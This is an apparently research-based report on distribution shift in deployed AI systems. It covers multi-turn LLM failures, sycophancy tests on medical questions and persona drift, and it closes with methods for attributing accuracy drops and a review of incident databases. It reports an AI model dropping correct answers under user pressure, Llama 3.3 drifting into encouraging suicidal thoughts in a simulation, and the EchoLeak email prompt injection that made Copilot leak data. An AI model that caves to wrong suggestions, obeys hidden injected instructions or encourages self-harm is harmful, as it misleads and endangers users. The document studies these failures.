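Laban and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of spreading a request over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic, summarising and other tasks, and split each into small pieces. One problem concerns a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long he will need, then reveals one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

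"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. When an instruction was split into pieces and given over several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received it all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance.

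The models lost consistency more than ability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,
unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, good and bad runs differed by about 50 points, a gap that could easily be missed by testing each conversation only once.

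The proposed explanation is that the model fills in missing details with assumptions, offers a full solution too soon and then builds on that solution even when new facts contradict it. A further test on four of the tasks supports this. The simulated user ended each conversation by repeating all the facts in one message, which raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it received the same facts in one message at the start. Both messages contained the same information, so the remaining 14-point gap must be due to the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers. The gain of about 17 points from repetition suggests that the model had also failed to use some facts from earlier messages.

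Laban and colleagues think the losses are larger in real conversations, since their simulated user always supplied every fact in the end. In the Bean trial, more than half of the users who began with an incomplete message never added to it, which supports their reasoning. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated user was unrealistically passive and never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the losses to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, and reports that rewriting the user's messages before the model received them recovered much of the lost performance. The 39% figure is probably too high for real users who notice an error, since they will often point it out, but it may be about right or too low for people who can't tell that the answer is wrong.

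The term "distribution shift" fits this failure well because the task and the correct answer stay the same and only the form of the input changes. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a request split across several messages as they would to the complete request, using each model's own single-message behaviour as the target. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This supports the description, since the models needed training on requests in the form people use rather than new knowledge. Chen and colleagues report that even the most advanced models still have the gap, but they tested their remedy only on far smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

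### Wrong suggestions from the user

People worried about their health often suggest their own explanations. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models by turning multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, the next message proposed another wrong answer and asked whether it wanted to stick or switch, and so on until the wrong answers ran out. In a second test, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model had to stay with "none of the above".

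The table shows results on MedQA, in percent.

| Model | Right answer, all options at once | Right answer kept to the end | "None of the above" kept to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 |

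Small risks add up over a conversation. A model that resists each wrong suggestion 90% of the time will resist four in a row only 66% of the time. Guo and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy a "conversation tax".

The average overstates this loss. Three versions of Qwen 3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all ended at about 6%, which is close to the chance of guessing four coin tosses in a row. That looks more like random answering than persuasion, perhaps because of how the test phrased its questions. Without those three, the average fall is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4. The size of the fall in the second test is also uncertain, because the starting rates that Guo and colleagues give for "none of the above" are identical to the accuracy figures from the first test, apparently by mistake. The final rates still show that even GPT-5.2 gave up a correct "none of the above"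 in about three conversations out of ten.

A third test examined whether models change their answers for good reasons. After a model had correctly chosen "none of the above", the next message proposed either the right answer or another wrong one. On difficult real cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of the right suggestions and 53.0% of the wrong ones. Qwen 3 (32B) accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, 47.2%.

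Guo and colleagues attribute much of this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. Developers tune models using people's ratings of their replies, and if raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. "Sycophancy" seems the better name for this fault, because the tendency comes from what the developers rewarded, and the model would show it in a laboratory as readily as in public. Distribution shift explains why the exam score did not reveal it, since an exam question never argues for a wrong answer. (Users who set out to break a chatbot's safeguards are a separate problem.)

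### Whether length itself does harm

Long conversations contain more misunderstandings and bad suggestions than short ones, so it is easy to confuse the effect of length with the effect of content. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, separated the two effects by asking 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural small talk, remarks on related topics, vague remarks about things that don't exist, or vague remarks that also pushed towards the wrong answer. The models could reply "I don't know".

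In most cases, longer conversations did no harm or helped. With procedural small talk, all three models became more accurate as the conversation grew, though two of them started out less accurate than when asked the question alone. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which became less accurate and less likely to answer "I don't know" as misleading remarks accumulated. The same remarks made the other two models more cautious without making them less accurate.

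These were small models answering simple questions, so the result may not hold for larger models or for conversations of several hundred messages. But it agrees with a smaller experiment by Laban and colleagues, who split the same instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. A developer who tested long conversations full of harmless chatter could therefore wrongly conclude that long conversations are safe.

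### Drift from the trained persona

After its first stage of training, an LLM can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it to reply as one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from that character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal replies to get a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

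The researchers then used other LLMs to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. In coding and writing tasks, the models stayed close to their normal position. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles as if in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature. Distance from the normal position was moderately correlated with harmful replies (r between 0.39 and 0.52). In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within their usual range reduced the problem.

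A model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written, rather than on the gradual wear that the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If so, long conversations would be risky largely because people disclose more as they go on, and an equally emotional first message might have a similar effect.

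Lu and colleagues used simulated users, not real ones, so some of the drift could come from the simulators. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate for 20 turns and found that some models pulled their partners towards their own style. But Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with three different simulators, so the simulators are less likely to explain the whole effect.

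Persona drift is distribution shift if developers trained the assistant character mainly on practical requests and users then talk to it about their grief. That is plausible, but Lu and colleagues did not examine the training data. The training may instead have included such conversations but not worked well on them, in which case the drift would be an ordinary weakness of the model.

### Bing Chat's turn limit

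Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and users soon began publishing strange and hostile replies from it. In *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a post about the first week, Microsoft traced these replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that the model could lose track of which question it was answering and tended to mirror the user's tone. Some people were using the chatbot for entertainment, which Microsoft told Fortune (2023) it "didn't entirely envision".

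Microsoft then limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and its reply. It reported that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. When it began to relax the limits, Microsoft said that long sessions are "not something we would typically find with internal testing".

Bing Chat is one of the clearest cases of distribution shift in a deployed chatbot, because Microsoft itself described how real conversations differed from its tests. Microsoft's limit on conversation length worked like a self-driving car's operational design domain, and it was easy to enforce because software can count turns much more reliably than a car can recognise a closed lane. But the limit also cut off harmless long conversations, and users asked for them back. Microsoft raised it in steps, reaching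 15 turns per session and 150 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

The tone-mirroring is closer to sycophancy. It may have been present in short sessions as well, where it had less time to build up.

### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness with more serious consequences. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a person to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

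The same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and contributed to his death. Neergaard and colleagues cite the case, Raine v. OpenAI, among the wrongful-death lawsuits that followed extended use of chatbots. The complaint gives only one side's account and can't establish whether the safeguards weakened over time or would have failed in a short exchange too. Standard tests should have caught the failure only in the second case.

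OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company had access to the conversations and little reason to exaggerate. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because "degrade" could refer to persona drift, instructions losing their influence as text accumulates, or gradual agreement with the user, and OpenAI did not say which. Distribution shift would be consistent with all three if the company had trained and tested the safeguards mostly on short exchanges, but it did not publish those details.

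OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes made by May 2026. The company trained ChatGPT to take more account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about serious concerns that carry over to a person's later conversations for a limited time. Without these notes, a request that is alarming in light of last week's conversation may look ordinary in a new one because, as with children's questions, the input lacks a fact that changes the right answer.

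In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20 safe responses in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 90, leaving either 70 failures or 10. The results also depend on how well the test conversations, which OpenAI designed to imitate high-risk situations, resemble real ones. The summaries used to carry information between conversations scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they may contain some errors that persist from one conversation to the next.

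### Models that work for hours or days

The same gap between tests and use affects models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built to work for very long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations, designed for shorter tasks, had missed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and that training for this skill helped. It now argues that evaluations should match real use in the mix and length of tasks.

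## How to tell distribution shift from other causes of a failure

Deployment conditions nearly always differ from the development data in some way, so distribution shift is easy to blame for a failure. To confirm it, an investigator has to show that a particular difference caused the failure and rule out other causes with the same symptoms. The six questions below, asked in order, help with this.

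| Question | What a yes suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model or the software around it change? | Software regression | Run the old and new versions on the same inputs |
| Does the system also fail on fresh data like the development data? | Biased data, leakage or overfitting | Collect new cases from the original source and have experts check the answers |
| Did the inputs or their meaning change? | Distribution shift | Compare the inputs, then compare accuracy on similar inputs |
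| Did someone choose the inputs to make the system fail? | Hostile use | Search the logs for repeated attempts and hidden instructions |
| Did the use go beyond what the developer or regulator had approved? | Scope creep | Compare the use with the approval documents |
| Would restoring the old conditions restore performance? | The changed conditions caused the failure | Undo one change at a time |

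The question about the model comes first because the later comparisons depend on the same system having run throughout. The investigation continues after a yes to one question, since several causes can act at once.

### Changes to the software

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. The cause was three changes Anthropic had made, which LeadDev lists. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April it limited the assistant to 25 words between actions. The symptoms varied so much that an outsider might have suspected new kinds of users or tasks instead. The underlying model stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code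 Quality Complaints* (2026), so checking the model alone would not have revealed the cause.

Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic explains that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company's tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

Running the old and new versions on the same recent inputs can settle such a case. If the old version gets 90% right and the new one 80%, the update is responsible for the difference. "Version" here has to include prompts, thresholds and all the code between the input and the final action. (The update that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses was a regression of this kind.)

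Regression and shift can also occur together, because developers often retrain a model when its data change. *TRACE* (2026) studies models retrained on shifted data, which may then do worse on the original data. It derives an upper limit on the change in error from four quantities, including how far the two models' outputs differ and a penalty for the shift. Developers can use this limit to decide whether a replacement looks safe, but not to determine how much of an observed drop came from regression and how much from shift.

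### Weaknesses already in the development data

If accuracy is also low on fresh cases from the original source, the new site is not the main reason for the failure. Leakage may have inflated the first test score, or the development data may have been biased in a way the test missed.

Wrong labels are especially hard to find, because a test with the same wrong labels counts the model's errors as correct. Suppose the doctors who labelled a set of X-rays overlooked a tenth of the fractures. A model that overlooks the same fractures will get a perfect score, even on new images that those doctors label. At a hospital with better labels, the model's accuracy will appear to fall although it makes the same mistakes as before. Only an independent check of the original labels can distinguish these labelling errors from concept shift.

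Thin coverage of a group is easier to detect. Suppose a model is right for 70% of patients in a group that makes up 2% of the development data, and for 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, so developers would miss the problem unless they measured the group's accuracy separately. They would also need a large test set, since 1,000 random cases would include only about 20 from the group.

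If that group later makes up 60% of users, overall accuracy will fall to 80%. This case involves both biased data and covariate shift. The shift causes the fall in average accuracy, but patients in the group received poor predictions from the first day, and a good development test would have revealed this weakness.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) show that the remedy depends on how under-represented a group is. They trained models on US census data to predict whether a person had a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or younger was about 17 percentage points less accurate on the general population. Training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy there from 66% to 73%. In a second experiment, the training data included older people, but too few. Reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without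 any new data.

### Changed people or changed records

A shift in the inputs can come from the people a system serves or from the software that records their data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, or because a fault stops the software from matching some customers to their listening records, so it enters zeros for them. The model receives similar inputs either way, but more customers will leave only in the first case. Both are distribution shifts, but they need different repairs.

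Leest and colleagues simulated each case and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, without new labels. Estimates that assumed the wrong source of the change were less accurate than simply assuming that performance had stayed the same. An estimate that assumed the customers had changed was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 when the fault was to blame. An estimate that assumed only the records had changed was off by 0.05 when the fault was to blame and by 0.41 when the customers had changed. Assuming that performance had stayed the same gave errors of 0.09 for the fault and 0.12 for the change in customers.

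*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference in how two hospitals recorded data. The researchers took a model that predicted unplanned readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that included 41.8% of the new patients. Their analysis pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, an input whose distribution and relation to readmission had both changed. Together, these changes suggested that the input's definition had changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After they corrected it, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant drop in any subgroup. An investigator who attributed the drop only to the hospitals' different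 populations would have missed this fault, which was easy to fix.

### Opponents and unapproved uses

Hostile inputs can also differ from the development data, but an opponent chooses them because they make the system fail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an attacker could make the assistant reveal private information by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing.

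Suppose one message in ten million triggers such a flaw. Ordinary users will hardly ever send it, and a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Once the developers fix the flaw, the attacker will look for another, whereas ordinary shift isn't a reaction to the fix. A sample of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to future ones.

Opponents can also cause concept shift. If fraudsters learn to imitate honest shoppers, a pattern of purchases that used to be safe becomes suspicious. Honest shoppers' habits may change at the same time, and transaction data alone may not show which group caused which change.

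Scope creep is a shift caused by a decision to extend a tool's use, as when a hospital uses a tool approved for adults to assess children. Data can also shift without such a decision, for example if the tool's adult patients gradually get older. The model might fail in the same way in both cases, so an investigator needs the approval documents and a record of who authorised the use to tell them apart.

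An unapproved use can also go well, so scope creep doesn't by itself explain a failure. It is often unclear what counts as scope creep for general-purpose chatbots, because their developers approve a wide range of uses. Ezell and colleagues mention a car dealer's chatbot that may answer a customer's unrelated research question. This goes beyond the dealer's purpose, but the underlying model may be able to answer the question.

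### Undoing one change at a time

The best evidence that a change caused a failure is that performance recovers when somebody reverses it. Leest and colleagues define the repair gain for a data fault j as

gain(j) = performance now with j repaired − performance now,

where everything else, including the current mix of customers, stays as it is. They estimate both terms by imitating the current conditions on older data whose outcomes are already known.

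In a 12-week simulation with five faults, the size of a fault poorly predicted how much repairing it would help. In week 6, the software failed to retrieve many customers' profiles, but repairing this would barely have helped. In week 9, correcting a mix-up of currency units offered by far the largest gain, but this repair appeared slightly harmful when the researchers left the change in customers out of their estimate. In week 12, updating stale listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

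These results come from faults that the researchers introduced themselves, so they knew where to look. Even so, their estimates missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall would have happened without the faults, and the researchers could not explain it.

A hospital can run stored records from its 2019 patients through the current system to see whether the system still works under the old conditions. Old data feeds are easier to restore than an old patient population, as the University of Michigan team showed with its infection model.

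### Dividing a drop between two causes

When two things have changed, an investigator may want to know how much each contributed to the failure. Suppose 80% of a model's development cases are easy and 20% are hard. The model is right on 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, or 91% overall. After release, half the cases are hard and accuracy on them has fallen to 65%, while accuracy on easy cases is unchanged. Overall accuracy is now 80%, a drop of 11 points.

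The table gives overall accuracy for each combination of old and new conditions.

| | 75% right on hard cases | 65% right on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases are hard | 91% | 89% |
| 50% of cases are hard | 85% | 80% |

Changing the case mix first lowers accuracy from 91% to 85%, and then changing the relation between inputs and answers lowers it to 80%, so the mix accounts for 6 points and the relation for 5. In the reverse order, accuracy falls to 89% and then to 80%, so the relation accounts for 2 points and the mix for 9. The two estimates for the mix differ by 3 points because the model has become worse on the same hard cases that have become more common.

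The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a total among contributors, averages each contributor's effect over all possible orders of adding them. It assigns 7.5 points to the case mix and 3.5 to the changed relation.

An operator choosing a repair needs to know how much accuracy each repair would recover on its own. Restoring the old mix would raise accuracy by 9 points, from 80% to 89%, and restoring the old accuracy on hard cases would raise it by 5, to 85%. These gains add up to 14 points, more than the model lost, because either repair would recover the same 3 points. Shapley values are better suited to a report in which the shares have to add up to the total loss.

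### Decomposition with real data

Real inputs rarely come sorted into two groups, and some may occur only before or only after release. Nobody can compare a model's old and new accuracy on inputs that occurred in only one period. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a "shared distribution" S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in development and deployment, they use

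s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Let R_dev(x) and R_dep(x) be the model's average loss on input x under the two sets of conditions, and let E denote an average over the distribution in its subscript. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

(E_S[R_dev] − E_dev[R_dev]) + E_S[R_dep − R_dev] + (E_dep[R_dep] − E_S[R_dep]).

The first term measures the effect of a move towards harder inputs that were already familiar. The middle term measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and answers. The last term measures poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in development. In the worked example, S contains about 68% easy and 32% hard cases, and the terms are 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points. The first and last terms add up to 7.8 points due to case mix, close to the Shapley figure.

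To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell development inputs from deployment inputs, then give more weight to inputs that the classifier can't confidently assign to the dataset they came from. The method requires correct answers for enough deployment cases to measure accuracy, but it doesn't require enough to train a new model. The two datasets must overlap, and the performance measure must be an average over individual cases, which rules out AUROC and F1.

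They tested the method on a shift they had created. They trained an employment model on people in West Virginia without education as an input, then used it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and about 2 to the different mix of people. Adding education to the inputs brought accuracy in Maryland back to 70%. The apparent concept shift was largely due to a missing input, as with vaccination in the COVID-19 example.

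The division also depends on how a model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. Each lost roughly 7 points. For the ordinary classifier, almost all of the loss came from changes in the image features it used. The other had been trained to represent old and new images similarly, and most of its loss came from a change in how features related to answers. The change in the world was the same for both, so neither division describes it independently of the model.

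### Shapley values for several causes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among more than two causes. They split the data-generating process into n mechanisms, such as the distribution of age or the distribution of blood pressure at a given age. For any set C of mechanisms, Val(C) is the change in performance when only those mechanisms take their deployment form. The share of mechanism d is

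Attr(d) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × (Val(C with d added) − Val(C)),

summed over all sets C that exclude d. With two mechanisms, this is the simple average in the worked example. With 10, there are 1,024 sets to evaluate, so the researchers use approximations when there are many mechanisms.

The method requires a causal diagram of how the variables influence one another. Zhang and colleagues assume that the diagram is correct and includes every relevant variable, and that investigators have observed them all. They also assume that the mechanisms can change independently and that the development data cover everything that occurs in deployment. The diagram matters because the same rise in error can have different explanations, depending on whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs. Data alone generally can't show which direction is right.

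In one test of a method that divides an increase in error among its causes, researchers moved a model that predicts death in intensive care from hospitals in the American Midwest to hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so age should explain part of the increase in error. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This supports the figure for age, but nobody knows the true shares of the other causes.

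Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object that Shapley values average over causally impossible orders. When only one causal order is possible, they recommend using it. Their formula for rates calculates the effect of case mix by multiplying each group's change in share by the difference between its old rate and the old overall rate. It calculates the effect of the changed relation by multiplying each group's change in rate by its new share. In the worked example, this gives 6 points for case mix and 5 for the changed relation. The objection is weaker here because hard cases could have become harder before or after they became more common, which makes both orders possible.

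Newer methods require less information but address narrower questions. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's average prediction has changed, for example because fewer loan applicants have low incomes. It requires neither a causal diagram nor correct answers, and it measures how much of the change remains unexplained. A bank could use it to find out why it is approving more loans, but not whether the approvals are right.

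Singh and colleagues test for a large loss of accuracy in any sizeable subgroup, again without a causal diagram. When a health-insurance model was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, they used the test results to update it only for the affected people. This raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.73. The uncertainty ranges of the two updates overlap, so the targeted one may not be better overall.

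### The evidence an investigator needs

All these methods compare two sets of data, but an incident report usually describes one event. If a car misses a stop sign, its camera footage can show the sign, but not how many similar signs were in the development data. Even the unusually complete records of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe could not show how many similar cases the development data contained.

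Ezell and colleagues list the information needed to investigate failures of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as web browsers. This includes the full inputs and outputs, the exact versions of the model and its surrounding software, a log of recent changes, and details of the tools. To establish distribution shift, an investigator also needs the development data, or a good description of it, and correct answers for a sample of recent cases.

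Public databases seldom have any of this, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. A journalist or injured user can describe the harm but rarely has access to the logs. Companies have the logs, but these may contain private conversations or trade secrets, and sharing them could expose the company to lawsuits. Some records are deleted or never kept. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. With 30 days of logs, an investigator looking into a decline that began six weeks ago would have no logs from before it began.

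Without such records, a label can hide differences between failures. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) of two crashes involving the same automated vehicle. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a database might list both under "distribution shift". An engineer would need to know what happened in each crash before attempting a repair.

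### Whether shift can be a root cause

Calling distribution shift the root cause of a failure is open to a serious objection. Patients always differ between hospitals, so a hospital that installs a model without testing it on its own patients is taking a foreseeable risk. If the model then fails, blaming shift makes the hospital's decision look like bad luck and leaves out the people who could have prevented the harm.

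The decision to skip a test does not by itself explain the failure. Another hospital might skip the same test and get good results because its patients happen to resemble the development data. An engineer who knows who skipped the test also still doesn't know whether to repair a data feed, move a threshold or retrain the model. Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as the result of a chain of causes, in which different people may need to correct different links. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB similarly faulted both the operator and Uber.

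The decision deserves more blame if a local test would have revealed the problem. A test at the University of Michigan did reveal the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, so a hospital that installed it without checking had little excuse. No test in 2019 could have shown how a model would perform during the pandemic, although hospitals still had to decide whether to monitor it. The objection to the words "root cause" is therefore sound, because they suggest that nothing lies behind the shift. The report should still record the change in the data, along with the decision that exposed people to it.

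## How often distribution shift is recorded as a cause

Incident databases show how often the people who compile them record distribution shift as a cause of failure. They reveal little about how often models lose accuracy in a new setting, or how often that loss harms someone. External tests suggest that loss of accuracy is common. Of the radiology algorithms that Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed, 81% did worse on outside data. Nobody seems to have a general figure for how often the loss causes harm.

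### Technical causes in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors rely mainly on news stories, legal claims and other public documents. The database contained more than 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Of the three classification schemes on the database's *List of taxonomies*, only Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) deals with technical causes. Coders had applied GMF to 188 incidents by September 2024, so about three-quarters of the incidents had no recorded technical cause.

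In the method described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), a coder first establishes what the system was for, which the press report nearly always states. The coder then uses general technical knowledge and earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose to infer what kind of model was probably involved, and finally infers why it failed. Coders mark each label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. In the first 41 incidents, 49% of labels were "known". That figure includes labels for the system's purpose, which are easy to assign, so the share for causes alone was probably lower.

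The most common technical cause listed on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is "Generalization Failure", which coders marked as known in 68 incidents and potential in 24. This is the nearest label to distribution shift, but it is broader, because a model that has overfitted its training data also fails on new cases from the same source. Concept drift has a separate GMF label, which is not among the five most common causes at either confidence level, so coders marked it as known in at most 36 incidents and potential in at most 15. Distribution shift could also have caused some of the incidents labelled "Limited Dataset" or "Distributional Bias".

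Sixty-eight near-certain diagnoses is surprisingly many for coders who had no access to the development data. Even the full logs of the Tempe crash could not confirm poor generalisation as the cause, and a news story contains far less information. Poor generalisation is still a natural guess when a self-driving car hits something unusual. Coders also consult the labels on earlier incidents, so if the first few coders blamed generalisation too readily, later ones would tend to do the same. The count therefore partly reflects what experts expect to go wrong with such systems.

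An older scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a similar category. Two coders independently classified each of about 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 35 under "Robustness", meaning that a system operated unsafely because of its environment, a change in that environment or the inputs it received. That would include most distribution shift, but also inputs that an attacker designed. The cause was unknown or unclear in another 22. CSET's newer scheme focuses on kinds of harm instead.

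### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the whole database but does not record technical causes. Its "causal" fields cover whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The description of these fields on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page mentions distribution shift only once, in an example of a risk with no definite timing.

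The closest category to distribution shift is "Lack of capability or robustness", with 253 of the 988 incidents on that page. It covers any system that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions, so it could include a chatbot that was always bad at arithmetic as well as a self-driving car that fails in snow because it had never encountered it.

A large language model assigns these labels by reading the incident reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of the model's harm ratings differed from a human's by one or two points on the severity scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the tracker, now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But more accurate classification would do little to identify distribution shift as a cause, because the reports rarely contain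 the evidence needed to identify it.

### Reports on medical devices

Medical device reports should be a better source, because US law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They point out that the system has no way to report covariate shift or concept drift, because neither counts as an adverse event.

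A report about one patient can rarely reveal distribution shift. If a model estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues contrast this with a model that estimates an 80% risk for each of 100 patients when only 30 are ill. That model is miscalibrated, but no single patient's report would show it.

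All 943 reports also omit the event's location, and 32% omit the date, so nobody could use them to check whether failures clustered at one hospital or followed a change of equipment. The categories are crude too. About 91% of the reports were filed as malfunctions. One false negative from a heart-scan analysis was filed as an injury, although the manufacturer later traced it to an analyst's mistake.

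Distribution shift may well have caused some of these malfunctions. The largest group, 319 reports, concerned a machine that identifies microbes by comparing them with known profiles. Most of these reports were of misidentifications, and many seemed to come from gaps in the machine's reference library. A microbe missing from the library is effectively an out-of-distribution input. The reports don't show how many of the errors involved missing microbes.

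Another set of 266 reports in the FDA's data, on machine-learning devices, covers 2015 to October 2021. When the reports were sorted by main cause, 203 concerned devices that had failed to capture any data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as broken or overheating parts. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266. Only 25 reports concerned wrong results from an algorithm, and 15 concerned faulty images or signals. Shift could have contributed to some of those 40, for example if a model received poorer images than it was developed on.

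It is often unclear whether the AI was involved at all. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 108 potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

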